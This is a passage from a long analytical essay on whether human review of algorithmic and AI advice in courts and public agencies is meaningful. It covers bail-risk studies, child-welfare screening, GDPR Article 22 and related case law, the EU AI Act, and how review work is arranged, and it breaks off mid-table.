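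Unlike studies of risk scores, the chat logs show directly what judges wanted from the machine. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information about law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and asked for help producing or editing text. In another fifth, the judge delegated substantive judicial work, such as assessing the right decision, or writing reasons or an order with little input from the judge. The specific training shifted use towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where the model was more likely to invent an answer.

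Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with a typical share of trained judges resolved 6.3% more cases a year, with no increase in the rate of appeals. This result is less certain than the figures on use, because court records were available only by district and covered only one year after the first judges received the tool. By the follow-up survey, about 55% of judges in the control group described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, so the trial partly compares JudgeGPT with whatever AI tools they had found for themselves.

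Judgments written by judges with access contained more text that a detection program classed as AI-generated. A language model compared each judge's earlier and later opinions, without labels showing which was which, and rated the later one better in 59% of comparisons for judges with the specific training, against 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the writing did not get worse and may have improved. But the model assessed only the texts, not how the judges reached their decisions.

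Appeals are a similarly limited check on delegation. A litigant who loses can challenge a misquoted statute, but she is unlikely to know that the judge asked a chatbot which side should win. The logs show that some judges did ask for that kind of help, but not whether a judge opened the footnotes, rewrote the draft or threw it away. A judge who asked JudgeGPT for reasons to refuse an injunction may have already decided to refuse it after hearing both sides, or may have been waiting to see whether the reasons sounded convincing.

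## When does a human's departure from the advice improve the decision?

Overriding the advice improves a decision when the advice was wrong and worsens it when the advice was right. A model in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review helps explain why a human might do better or worse than the advice.

### Useful facts and noise

A risk tool uses recorded facts (X), such as a person's age, charges and criminal record. The judge has these facts too, but she may also learn facts missing from the tool's data (U). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. The judge also picks up noise (ε), which covers cues with little or no bearing on the question, such as the defendant's demeanour or her own tiredness.

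system's prediction = f(X)

human's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

f is how the system turns information into a prediction, and g is how the human does. If both handle X equally well, departing from the advice improves the human's decision only when she gains more from U than she loses to noise.

U is often hard to tell from noise. Suppose a defendant stares at the floor throughout his hearing. His manner is useful information if people who do this are more likely to return to court, perhaps because they are ashamed, but it is noise if he is just shy. The judge has to decide without knowing which, and if she keeps him in jail, she will never find out whether he would have come back.

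### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an official decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and the advice is wrong in 300 of them. She overrides it in 200 cases. Each override of wrong advice removes an error and each override of right advice adds one:

errors = 300 − overrides of wrong advice + overrides of right advice

| | Overrides of wrong advice | Overrides of right advice | Errors |
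|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 200 overrides at random | 60 | 140 | 380 |
| Some skill | 90 | 110 | 320 |
| More skill | 120 | 80 | 260 |

The official with some skill can spot bad advice, since the advice is wrong in 45% of the cases where she overrides it, compared with 30% if she had picked cases at random. She still makes 20 more errors than if she had always followed the advice, because overrides reduce errors only when more than half of them correct one.

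Improving on the advice by overriding it becomes harder as the advice gets more accurate. If the advice were wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, random overrides would correct an error 10% of the time, so a human decision-maker would need to be five times better than chance to break even.

The table treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let p be the share of overrides that correct an error, c_correct the cost avoided by correcting one, and c_spoil the cost of introducing one. The average gain from an override is p × c_correct − (1 − p) × c_spoil, so overriding pays when

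p > c_spoil / (c_correct + c_spoil)

Suppose a court considers it twice as bad to jail someone who would have attended their hearing as to release someone who then misses it. A judge who releases a defendant against advice to detain avoids the worse error if she is right and makes the lesser one if she is wrong, so she needs to be right only a third of the time to break even. A judge who detains a defendant against advice to release needs to be right two-thirds of the time. A judge who is right in 45% of her overrides in each direction should therefore keep making the lenient ones and stop making the harsh ones. Data cannot establish that one error is twice as bad as the other, so someone has to make that judgment before anyone can say whether her overrides help.

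### Why researchers can't simply count the errors

Real courts rarely have the figures for such a table. When a judge detains someone, researchers cannot observe what that person would have done if released, which they call the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the problem arises because the data come from the same decision process that researchers are trying to improve.

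Researchers can't test whether judges make good use of U, the information missing from the record, by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. That assumption fails whenever judges do use U well. Suppose two men have identical records, and the judge releases one because his sister offers to drive him to court and detains the other because he has threatened a witness. The first man's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the second would have behaved if released.

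Researchers also face the omitted payoff problem when a decision-maker has aims that the measured outcome leaves out. If they evaluate Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants only by later crimes, they cannot distinguish a judge who thought prison wrong for a 19-year-old from one who misjudged his risk of reoffending.

Both problems are easier to handle in bail cases, where the law often limits judges to predicting what a defendant will do before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also uses the fact that cases in New York City were assigned to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. Both groups of judges therefore saw similar defendants, so the researchers could use the extra defendants released by lenient judges to infer how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants jailed by even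 the most lenient judges, the researchers tried different assumptions.

In one simulation, an algorithm that chose whom to release cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released defendants with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones.

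Noise also seems to have been part of the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges, and its choices led to less crime than the judges' own. The model had learned the judges' general habits, including bad ones, but not what made them treat similar cases differently from day to day. If those differences had mostly reflected useful knowledge of U, the model should have done worse than the judges.

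The large gains assume that a court would follow the algorithm's ranking completely, which judges given real scores have not done. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied the same New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. An algorithm that replaced judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes improved on judges alone. When it replaced all their decisions, whether it improved on them depended on the relative weight given to jailing fewer people and preventing misconduct.

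### The judges who beat the algorithm

Kleinberg's judges never saw the algorithm he tested, so they were not overriding it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who did see a tool's advice. They analysed 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where each judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation.

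One study compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 defendants out of 100, the study estimated how many would have misbehaved if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the tool's designers but ranks defendants as the tool does would get the same result as the tool. She does worse only if she makes worse choices about which people to release. The method therefore doesn't require deciding how bad each kind of error is.

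About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

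The random benchmark comes from an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if the court released everyone. Among those whom judges actually released, 15.9% misbehaved, so the people they detained appear to have been less risky than the people they let go. Releasing everyone would still increase the number who misbehave, from about 132 in every 1,000 defendants to about 147, because judges released only 83%. On these figures, about 15 of the 170 people detained, or 9%, would have misbehaved, though this estimate is rough.

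The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The data were too noisy to identify them individually with confidence, so the researchers compared a somewhat larger group of probable high performers with the rest. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often and used the recorded facts similarly, but they differed in how they used information the tool left out.

The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports mentioned an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges reduced their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over their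 next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources when deciding whether to set cash bail, and less to race. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who did well. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

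Angelova and colleagues interpret these differences as skill in separating useful information from noise. But the stronger judges also ordered drug or alcohol conditions and supervision more often, and some of their success may have come from that. A defendant who gets treatment for his addiction may come to court because of it. In the model of X, U and noise, the judge only forecasts the outcome, but her decision can also change it.

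The setting also gave judges little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him nothing. The study is therefore strong evidence against letting judges override a decent score after skimming a report, but weaker evidence about judges who have questioned the defendant and heard from his lawyer.

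Algorithms don't always predict better than judges, either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the Dane County trial, following the PSA's recommendations would have led to more errors and more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's unaided decisions. Some of that may reflect where the tool's designers set the threshold for recommending cash bail rather than how well it ranked defendants. Still, a court can't assume from the New York results that judges should defer to its own tool.

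Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the best judges use. If someone records addiction reliably, it moves from the facts the algorithm lacks (U) to the facts it uses (X), and a judge no longer has an advantage from knowing about it. She would keep her advantage only for facts that are too rare, too new or too hard to record in a data field, which are also the hardest for researchers to study.

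### When the advice rests on a mistake

Human overrides look better in studies of child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records to give the worker a risk score from 1 to 20.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault to test whether workers would notice the errors. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was miscalculated, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and could check the family's records, so they could notice an implausible score.

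This extends the model, which assumes that the system has X right. When it doesn't, a human with another source for the same facts can help without knowing anything unusual about the family, because a score based on the wrong records may look odd to anyone who knows them. The result doesn't show that workers could also spot errors in a tool that was working properly, since a correctly calculated score that is wrong may still look reasonable.

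Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of decisions in the same county for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Following the algorithm alone would have led to a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

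The effect on accuracy was less clear. A smaller racial gap is an improvement if the algorithm was sending investigators to Black families who didn't need them, but not if workers were leaving Black children in danger. The usual check is whether the county later removed the child from home, but an investigation can itself lead to a removal, so this outcome partly depends on the decision being tested. The workers' overrides clearly narrowed the gap and are probably better than chance at catching faulty scores, but one result doesn't imply the other.

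### Questions without a later answer

Many legal questions have no outcome as clear as whether a defendant comes to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk scores partly because it is much harder to measure whether a legal opinion is correct or an award of damages is appropriate. Angelova and colleagues likewise limit their method to decisions with a known and measurable aim, so they exclude sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once.

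Appeals provide some check, but they show whether a higher court agreed, and only in cases where someone appealed. A panel of experts could read the file, but they might agree because they share the same habits. For the disability claimant who missed two appointments because she was in hospital, an official can get the dates of her stay right or wrong. Whether the stay excuses her depends on the purpose of the rule, and later events in her life can't settle that.

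A system can also be right about the facts without settling the legal question. *Judging facts, judging norms*, a study of how people label data for machine learning, found that they answer differently when asked whether something breaks a rule than when asked about the facts the rule depends on. Software can supply facts for a moral or legal judgment, and the study's examples include reoffending scores used in bail and sentencing. A judge may accept that a man has a 60% chance of reoffending and still reject the sentence that someone has attached to that figure. If he later reoffends, that alone does not make her departure an error.

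Solove and Matsumi go further and argue that human and machine decisions can't be compared, because decisions about people involve emotion and moral judgment that machines can't supply. Their argument is persuasive for sentencing but less so for bail in the city Angelova studied, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges there had the same task as the algorithm, and those who jailed low-risk people because of a shocking case the day before did it worse.

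### Individual justice

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, gives a reason for human judgment that doesn't depend on humans being more accurate. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), he bases it on individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. Because a statistical system must generalise from other cases, Binns concludes that only human judgment can serve individual justice, which means better data would not remove the need for it.

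Humans generalise too, as Tata's judges do when they recognise a "professional shoplifter", so Binns's argument is stronger if it concerns what a human can do when a case doesn't fit the type. An official may begin with the type "someone who doesn't bother to turn up", but she can open the hospital letter and see that it changes the question, even if she has never had a claim like this before. A score built from past claims can reflect the letter only if someone has already designed it to include that kind of information.

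Individual justice also conflicts with treating like cases alike, as Binns acknowledges. Suppose a judge departs from a recommended prison sentence because the defendant looks after his disabled mother. That reason should then apply to every defendant who looks after a disabled parent, including those whose lawyers never mentioned it. If the judge refuses to extend it to them, she has unfairly favoured this defendant. A good individual decision therefore seems to imply a general rule that nobody had thought to write before the case arose.

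When there is no outcome to score, other people can still assess an override by asking whether the judge's reason bears on the case, whether it is true, and whether she would accept it for someone else. Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants passes these tests fairly easily, since many people think youth reduces blame. Their harsher departures for black defendants do not, whatever individual circumstances a judge might have had in mind. These questions are less precise than an error rate, and a judge can prepare good answers afterwards, but they at least prevent decision-makers from using "individual justice" to excuse any decision.

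A human can also contribute by listening. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others into what makes people think a legal procedure is fair. People want a chance to put their side, an authority who seems to be trying to be fair, respectful treatment and even-handedness. When they think the procedure was fair, they are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them. Peluso Lopes argues that using AI to make judicial decisions can damage this sense of fairness in ways that human bias does not.

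But people value the chance to speak even when it is unlikely to affect the result. A court could therefore improve defendants' opinion of it by adding a sympathetic official who changes nothing, much as the professionals Tata describes can make a guilty plea look freely given. In the city Angelova studied, judges had usually decided before the defendant appeared on the screen. A warmer judge might have left a defendant feeling better treated, but his explanation that he missed his last hearing because nobody told him the date had changed would usually still have come after the decision.

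## What does the law require of the human?

Some legal rules on human involvement concern the person, such as whether an official has the authority and competence to reject a system's advice. Others concern whether the official considered the case herself when making the decision. A few concern how the advice was produced. A well-trained benefits official with full power to grant a disability claim would satisfy a rule about the person, even if the summary on her screen omitted the claimant's hospital letter.

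### Decisions based "solely" on automation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where legislation allows it, or where the person explicitly consents (Davis and Schwemer, *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, 2023). Police and criminal courts come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule, so Article 22 matters most for benefits, visas and other administrative or civil decisions.

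An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by employing someone to approve every automated decision. In joint guidelines in 2018, Europe's data protection regulators said that human oversight must be more than "just a token gesture". They expect the overseer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The official who approves a refusal within seconds has the authority and probably the competence. She doesn't meet the standard because she hasn't considered the data, but the guidelines set no minimum review time or rate of disagreement that would prove that she hasn't.

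Davis and Schwemer think this approach wrongly assumes that only the last step counts as a decision. They imagine a tool that finds similar past cases to help a public employee decide on a welfare benefit. They argue that the tool's output can also be a decision if it leads to a particular result for the claimant, even though an employee makes the final one. They acknowledge the obvious objection that the word "solely" then seems to have no effect.

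### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The company said it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

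The court was worried about a gap in protection. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could refuse to explain it on the grounds that it had made no decision. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains.

This test covers the process as well as the person who makes the final decision, but "draws strongly" is hard to measure. The Dane County judge agreed with most of the PSA's recommendations even without seeing them, so a court that knew only the agreement rate could easily mistake agreement for reliance. It is also unclear how far the ruling covers an agency that scores its own applicants, because the agency would hold all the information and the gap that worried the court would not arise.

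In February 2025 the court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

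The ruling requires nothing of the human reviewer, but it could make a review more useful. If an agency told the disability claimant that she would have passed if she had missed no appointments, she would know to send the hospital letter.

### Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined reviewers more closely in April 2023, when it ruled on claims by Uber and Ola drivers. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the processes that the court treated as automated decisions included assigning rides, calculating prices and fraud scores, and deactivating drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud.

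Uber said that employees had reviewed the deactivations, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and they had not spoken to the drivers. Uber had to supply evidence that their involvement was real, so the court did not have to work out what the reviewers were thinking. These were disputes with private companies, but a benefits agency that relied on an unnamed reviewer would have the same difficulty showing that the review was real.

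In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. The draft covers the reviewer, the design of the technology, the working process and the organisation's governance, which makes it broader than a test of authority and competence. A regulator could, for example, consider a target of 40 decisions a day as part of the working process, even if the reviewer has both authority and competence.

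### A proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi thought this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

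According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the governments agreed a negotiating position on the whole package in October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

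### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the human's role through the design of the software. Under Article 14, the developer of a "high-risk" system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

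Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 and Article 22 require different kinds of human involvement. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a gate, a human without whom no decision can be made. Article 14 requires someone who is able and prepared to correct the system. A judge who signs every ruling is a gate, but she may know too little about the software to correct it. If she has both roles, she must also check a process she is part of, which Baum and Laux treat as a problem for designers to solve.

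The Act's list of high-risk uses covers much of the work discussed here. It includes systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. It also includes police tools that assess the risk of reoffending, and tools that help officials examine asylum and visa applications or decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. It does not include purely administrative court software, such as a program that removes names from judgments.

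The law also exempts some systems that only carry out a preparatory task and don't materially influence the outcome, unless they profile people. This fits the legal-analytical view that preparation comes before the decision, but on the social-process view, much of the decision happens during preparation. An agency might sincerely regard a summary of an asylum interview as preparatory, even though the official may know the applicant's story mainly through that summary.

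These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that legislators postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems that affect fundamental rights, including those used in justice.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't fully define the phrase, but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling. It also lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

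The Act puts the word "meaningful" into the statute but also allows more automation. Organisations can now make most significant decisions without a human if they tell the affected person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so they would probably cover the disability claim. For many other decisions, a human need only get involved afterwards if the affected person asks, which helps people who realise that something has gone wrong and have the energy to complain.

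The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI predates the Act but is more specific, covering both the reviewer and how they make the decision. Under the guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and not apply the recommendation routinely.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that law and policy in Britain treat meaningful human involvement as a primary safeguard, although research casts doubt on reviewers who lack training, time or information. They also find a possible conflict with equality law. A tool that predicts reoffending might withhold its prediction whenever it is close to 50:50, leaving the officer to decide alone. Predictions are often less certain for groups under-represented in the data, so officers would decide without the tool's help more often for people in those groups.

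Sargeant and colleagues argue that this two-track procedure risks unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. They think it is legally safer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they leave open whether the flags would improve decisions. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a person always benefits from more human judgment in their case.

### Warnings to American judges

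In State v Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentencing in which the judge had referred to the defendant's high COMPAS scores. Eric Loomis argued that the scores denied him an individualized sentence because they came from data about groups, and that he could not check them because Northpointe kept the weights secret. The court rejected his constitutional claims but placed conditions on using COMPAS. Paul Daly's *Artificial Administration in Action* (2019) sets out these conditions.

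Judges must take account of four warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

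The score also cannot be the determinative factor, and the judge must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence.

The warnings tell a judge to be careful with the score but not how much weight to give it. If a black defendant scores 8, the judge still doesn't know whether to treat it as a 7, as a 5 or as no evidence at all. The warnings may also lose whatever effect they have once she has read them in a hundred reports.

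Judges can easily satisfy the requirement for independent reasons, because a serious offence or a long record nearly always provides some. Loomis's own judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but the trademark cases Beebe studied suggest that judges can reach a result first, and that their findings on other factors can then follow from it. A concurring opinion that Daly quotes would have required the judge to evaluate on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence, which would at least have given an appeal court something specific to examine.

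The majority also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. But it allowed them to use the scores when considering whether an offender could safely be supervised in the community, which is almost the same question as whether to imprison a defendant who is on the border between prison and probation.

Daly reads Loomis as an attempt to let statistics inform sentencing while still basing it on moral judgment. He doubts that the compromise will last, particularly because of automation bias. The court had little evidence that judges would treat the scores as it hoped, and its conditions mostly govern how judges explain their sentences.

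### Delegating and fettering

Common-law courts had rules about who must decide long before computers existed. When a statute gives an official a decision to make, she must not delegate it without authority. She also must not fetter her discretion by binding herself in advance to a policy that allows no exceptions. An official who adopts every score from an automated system without thinking arguably breaks both rules.

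Legislation can remove the first problem. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make British benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The Act does not require the officer to look at or decide the individual claim.

Requiring a human to have made the decision can also hurt the person it affects. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), an Australian tax officer used a computer template to send a man a letter that appeared to offer to settle his tax debt, including the interest, for a lump sum. He paid, but the tax office then asked for more interest. The Federal Court ruled two to one that the letter did not bind the office, because the officer had never gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. If courts applied this reasoning generally, an agency could disown its software's mistakes when they favoured the public.

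The leading English case on fettering is British Oxygen v Minister of Technology (1971). The government had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because an authority may have a firm policy as long as it will listen to someone with something new to say.

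Under this rule, an official who follows a tool's advice 99% of the time may be acting lawfully, because lawfulness depends on how she would respond to a good reason for an exception. The "would" in the working test is similar. An English agency's list of approved reasons for departing from a score, like the Bernalillo County jail's list of 14, would be vulnerable to legal challenge if officers could never act on a reason outside it.

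### Hearing through a summary

Courts have also considered officials who rely on other people's summaries. In Morgan v United States (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the decision-maker must consider the evidence, although subordinates may sift and analyse it first. Five years later, in the same dispute, the court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision. American law therefore requires officials to consider the evidence but makes it difficult to question them about whether they did.

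In the Australian case Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend (1986), a minister had to decide whether to grant land to Aboriginal claimants. A mining company had written to earlier ministers to correct the record about the location of a uranium deposit, but the department's summary left the correction out. The High Court held that the minister had failed to consider something the law required him to consider, even though he had never seen the letters.

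The same reasoning could help the disability claimant. If the law required the agency to consider why she missed her appointments, and the agency held the hospital letter, a court could set aside the refusal even if the official had carefully read a defective summary. Nobody would need to prove that the official was lazy or deferred to the computer. The rule doesn't cover trivial omissions or facts that never reached the agency.

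### Guidance for judges

Official guidance to judges mostly emphasises personal responsibility. In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance on AI, updated in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. It accepts that AI can help summarise text but advises against using it for legal research that the judge can't verify. Interim guidance for American federal courts, also from 2025, cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals likewise treat AI as an aid to human judges rather than a substitute for them.

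This kind of responsibility is clear when something goes wrong, as it did for the two American judges who withdrew their rulings, but it does less to help a litigant discover the problem. Under the English guidance, judges generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. They have good reasons not to publish every note and draft, but a losing party may then never learn that a language model summarised her evidence.

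### Rules for one person, work done by many

Most of these rules focus on one human at one moment. The social-process view suggests that this moment will often come too late in the process. If a language model drafted the report on Carrie Villiers, the judge could have full authority and give independent reasons without ever learning of her denial. The AI Act's rule on systems for judicial authorities might not even cover a tool used by social workers, depending on whom the developer meant it for.

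Rules that cover the steps before the human's decision work better. SCHUFA applies to whoever produces an influential score, and Peko-Wallsend applies to what the department knew. In Amato, the Australian court dealt with Robodebt without asking whether an officer had been meaningfully involved. Even an attentive officer could not have proved the debt from averaged figures. Ordinary rules of evidence may provide some of the best protection against automated advice.

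The law still has a good reason to single out one person. Tata warned that when many people shape a decision, each can blame the others. A named judge's reasons can at least be challenged on appeal, and she can send back a bad report. But the rules go wrong when they treat her as the only person whose work needs checking.

In a related criticism, Koulu (2020) argues in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* that legal decisions need human discretion because unusual cases call for context and common sense, and that people want to feel another human has heard them. She cites Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that some of a court's apparent inefficiency may be useful because pauses give judges time to think. A system that removes those pauses could weaken judges' discretion without changing their legal powers.

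### An empty procedure?

Koulu thinks human oversight appeals to lawmakers partly because it is easy to add. Courts and agencies already have human decision-makers, and software can record that one of them pressed a button. But people are poor at supervising automated systems, partly because of boredom and automation bias, and the system's designers may now be making the important choices. Oversight could then become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone. It may also give the organisation someone to blame. Koulu borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes responsibility for a system she could barely control.

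Koulu acknowledges that agencies already make many routine decisions without real discretion, and that officials can simulate a human encounter. But she criticises policymakers for assuming that oversight would protect people without specifying what had to happen between the human and the system. Ben Green has since argued more broadly against policies that rely on human oversight.

The best reply is that courts can at least enforce a procedural duty. They can ask who reviewed a case, what training the reviewer had, which documents they opened and whether they spoke to the person. Uber lost on questions like these. Courts can't order an official to have an open mind, and in sentencing they often can't say which outcome was correct. Koulu wrote before the Uber and SCHUFA rulings, and European courts have since given "meaningful" more content than it had in the policy papers she criticised.

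An organisation can respond to such a ruling by improving its paperwork. Uber could train its reviewers, record their qualifications and have them telephone each driver, and still approve the same deactivations. But some of these steps are likely to create a real chance of a different result. A driver may tell the reviewer that someone else was using his account, and she will find that harder to ignore once she has recorded it.

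Enforcement also depends on someone bringing a case. Uber's drivers were organised and knew that an app controlled their work, but asylum applicants whose interviews a model has summarised may not know there is anything to challenge.

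## How would the work have to be arranged for the human's part to count?

An agency could comply with most of these rules and still leave its officials with little to contribute. How much they contribute depends largely on choices the agency makes before they open a case file, beginning with which task it gives the system.

### Which task the system gets

The safest choice may be to give the system clerical work and keep it away from the decision. British planning authorities have to publish the documents in each planning application but protect the personal information in them, so staff spend a lot of time removing names and addresses. Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, describe a system for this work that four authorities began piloting in autumn 2025. It lists the personal details in a document, suggests entries for fields such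 as the title and date, and can mark features on a plan, such as the north arrow. A planning officer has to confirm each personal detail before the software removes it. The system doesn't advise on whether the applicant should get planning permission.

In a controlled test before the pilot, the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35, and users accepted 92% of the suggestions. These are the developers' own figures, and Barber works for the company whose planning software the system runs in.

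The system found 94% of the addresses in the test documents. An officer who carefully checks every item on its list will still miss the other 6%, because they aren't on the list. She could find them by reading the whole document, but she would lose some of the time the system had saved.

An agency that wants more than clerical help can still limit what the system does alone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes such a limit for software that ranks households for humanitarian aid, though nobody has yet trained the model on real data. The software may put people in a queue for human review, but it may not reject anyone. This rule would protect a benefits claimant from automatic refusal. It protects people less when money is short, because those near the bottom of the queue are in effect rejected if the budget runs out before their turn.

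### Informing or recommending

A system can set out the facts of a case without recommending a decision. The official then has to work out the answer herself, which takes longer and loses the benefit of good recommendations but avoids the influence of bad ones. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that when the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than those who saw none. Adding written reasoning made participants more likely to follow a wrong suggestion, while highlighting parts of the text made no significant difference. If officials respond the same way, a language model's fluent explanations could make its bad recommendations harder to reject.

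Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi, which shows its assessment of a prisoner's risk with one button to confirm it and another to modify it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. A group in which 18% reoffend may still be much riskier than other prisoners, so the low rate doesn't mean that officials should have rejected four out of five high ratings. But officials probably don't know the 18% figure, and the screen doesn't prompt them for their own assessment.

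### Judging before seeing the advice

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask people for their own judgment first. They gave 150 members of the public in Spain three criminal cases, each with witness statements that pointed to guilt or to innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and so did a fictitious AI, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own judgment and half saw it afterwards.

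| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
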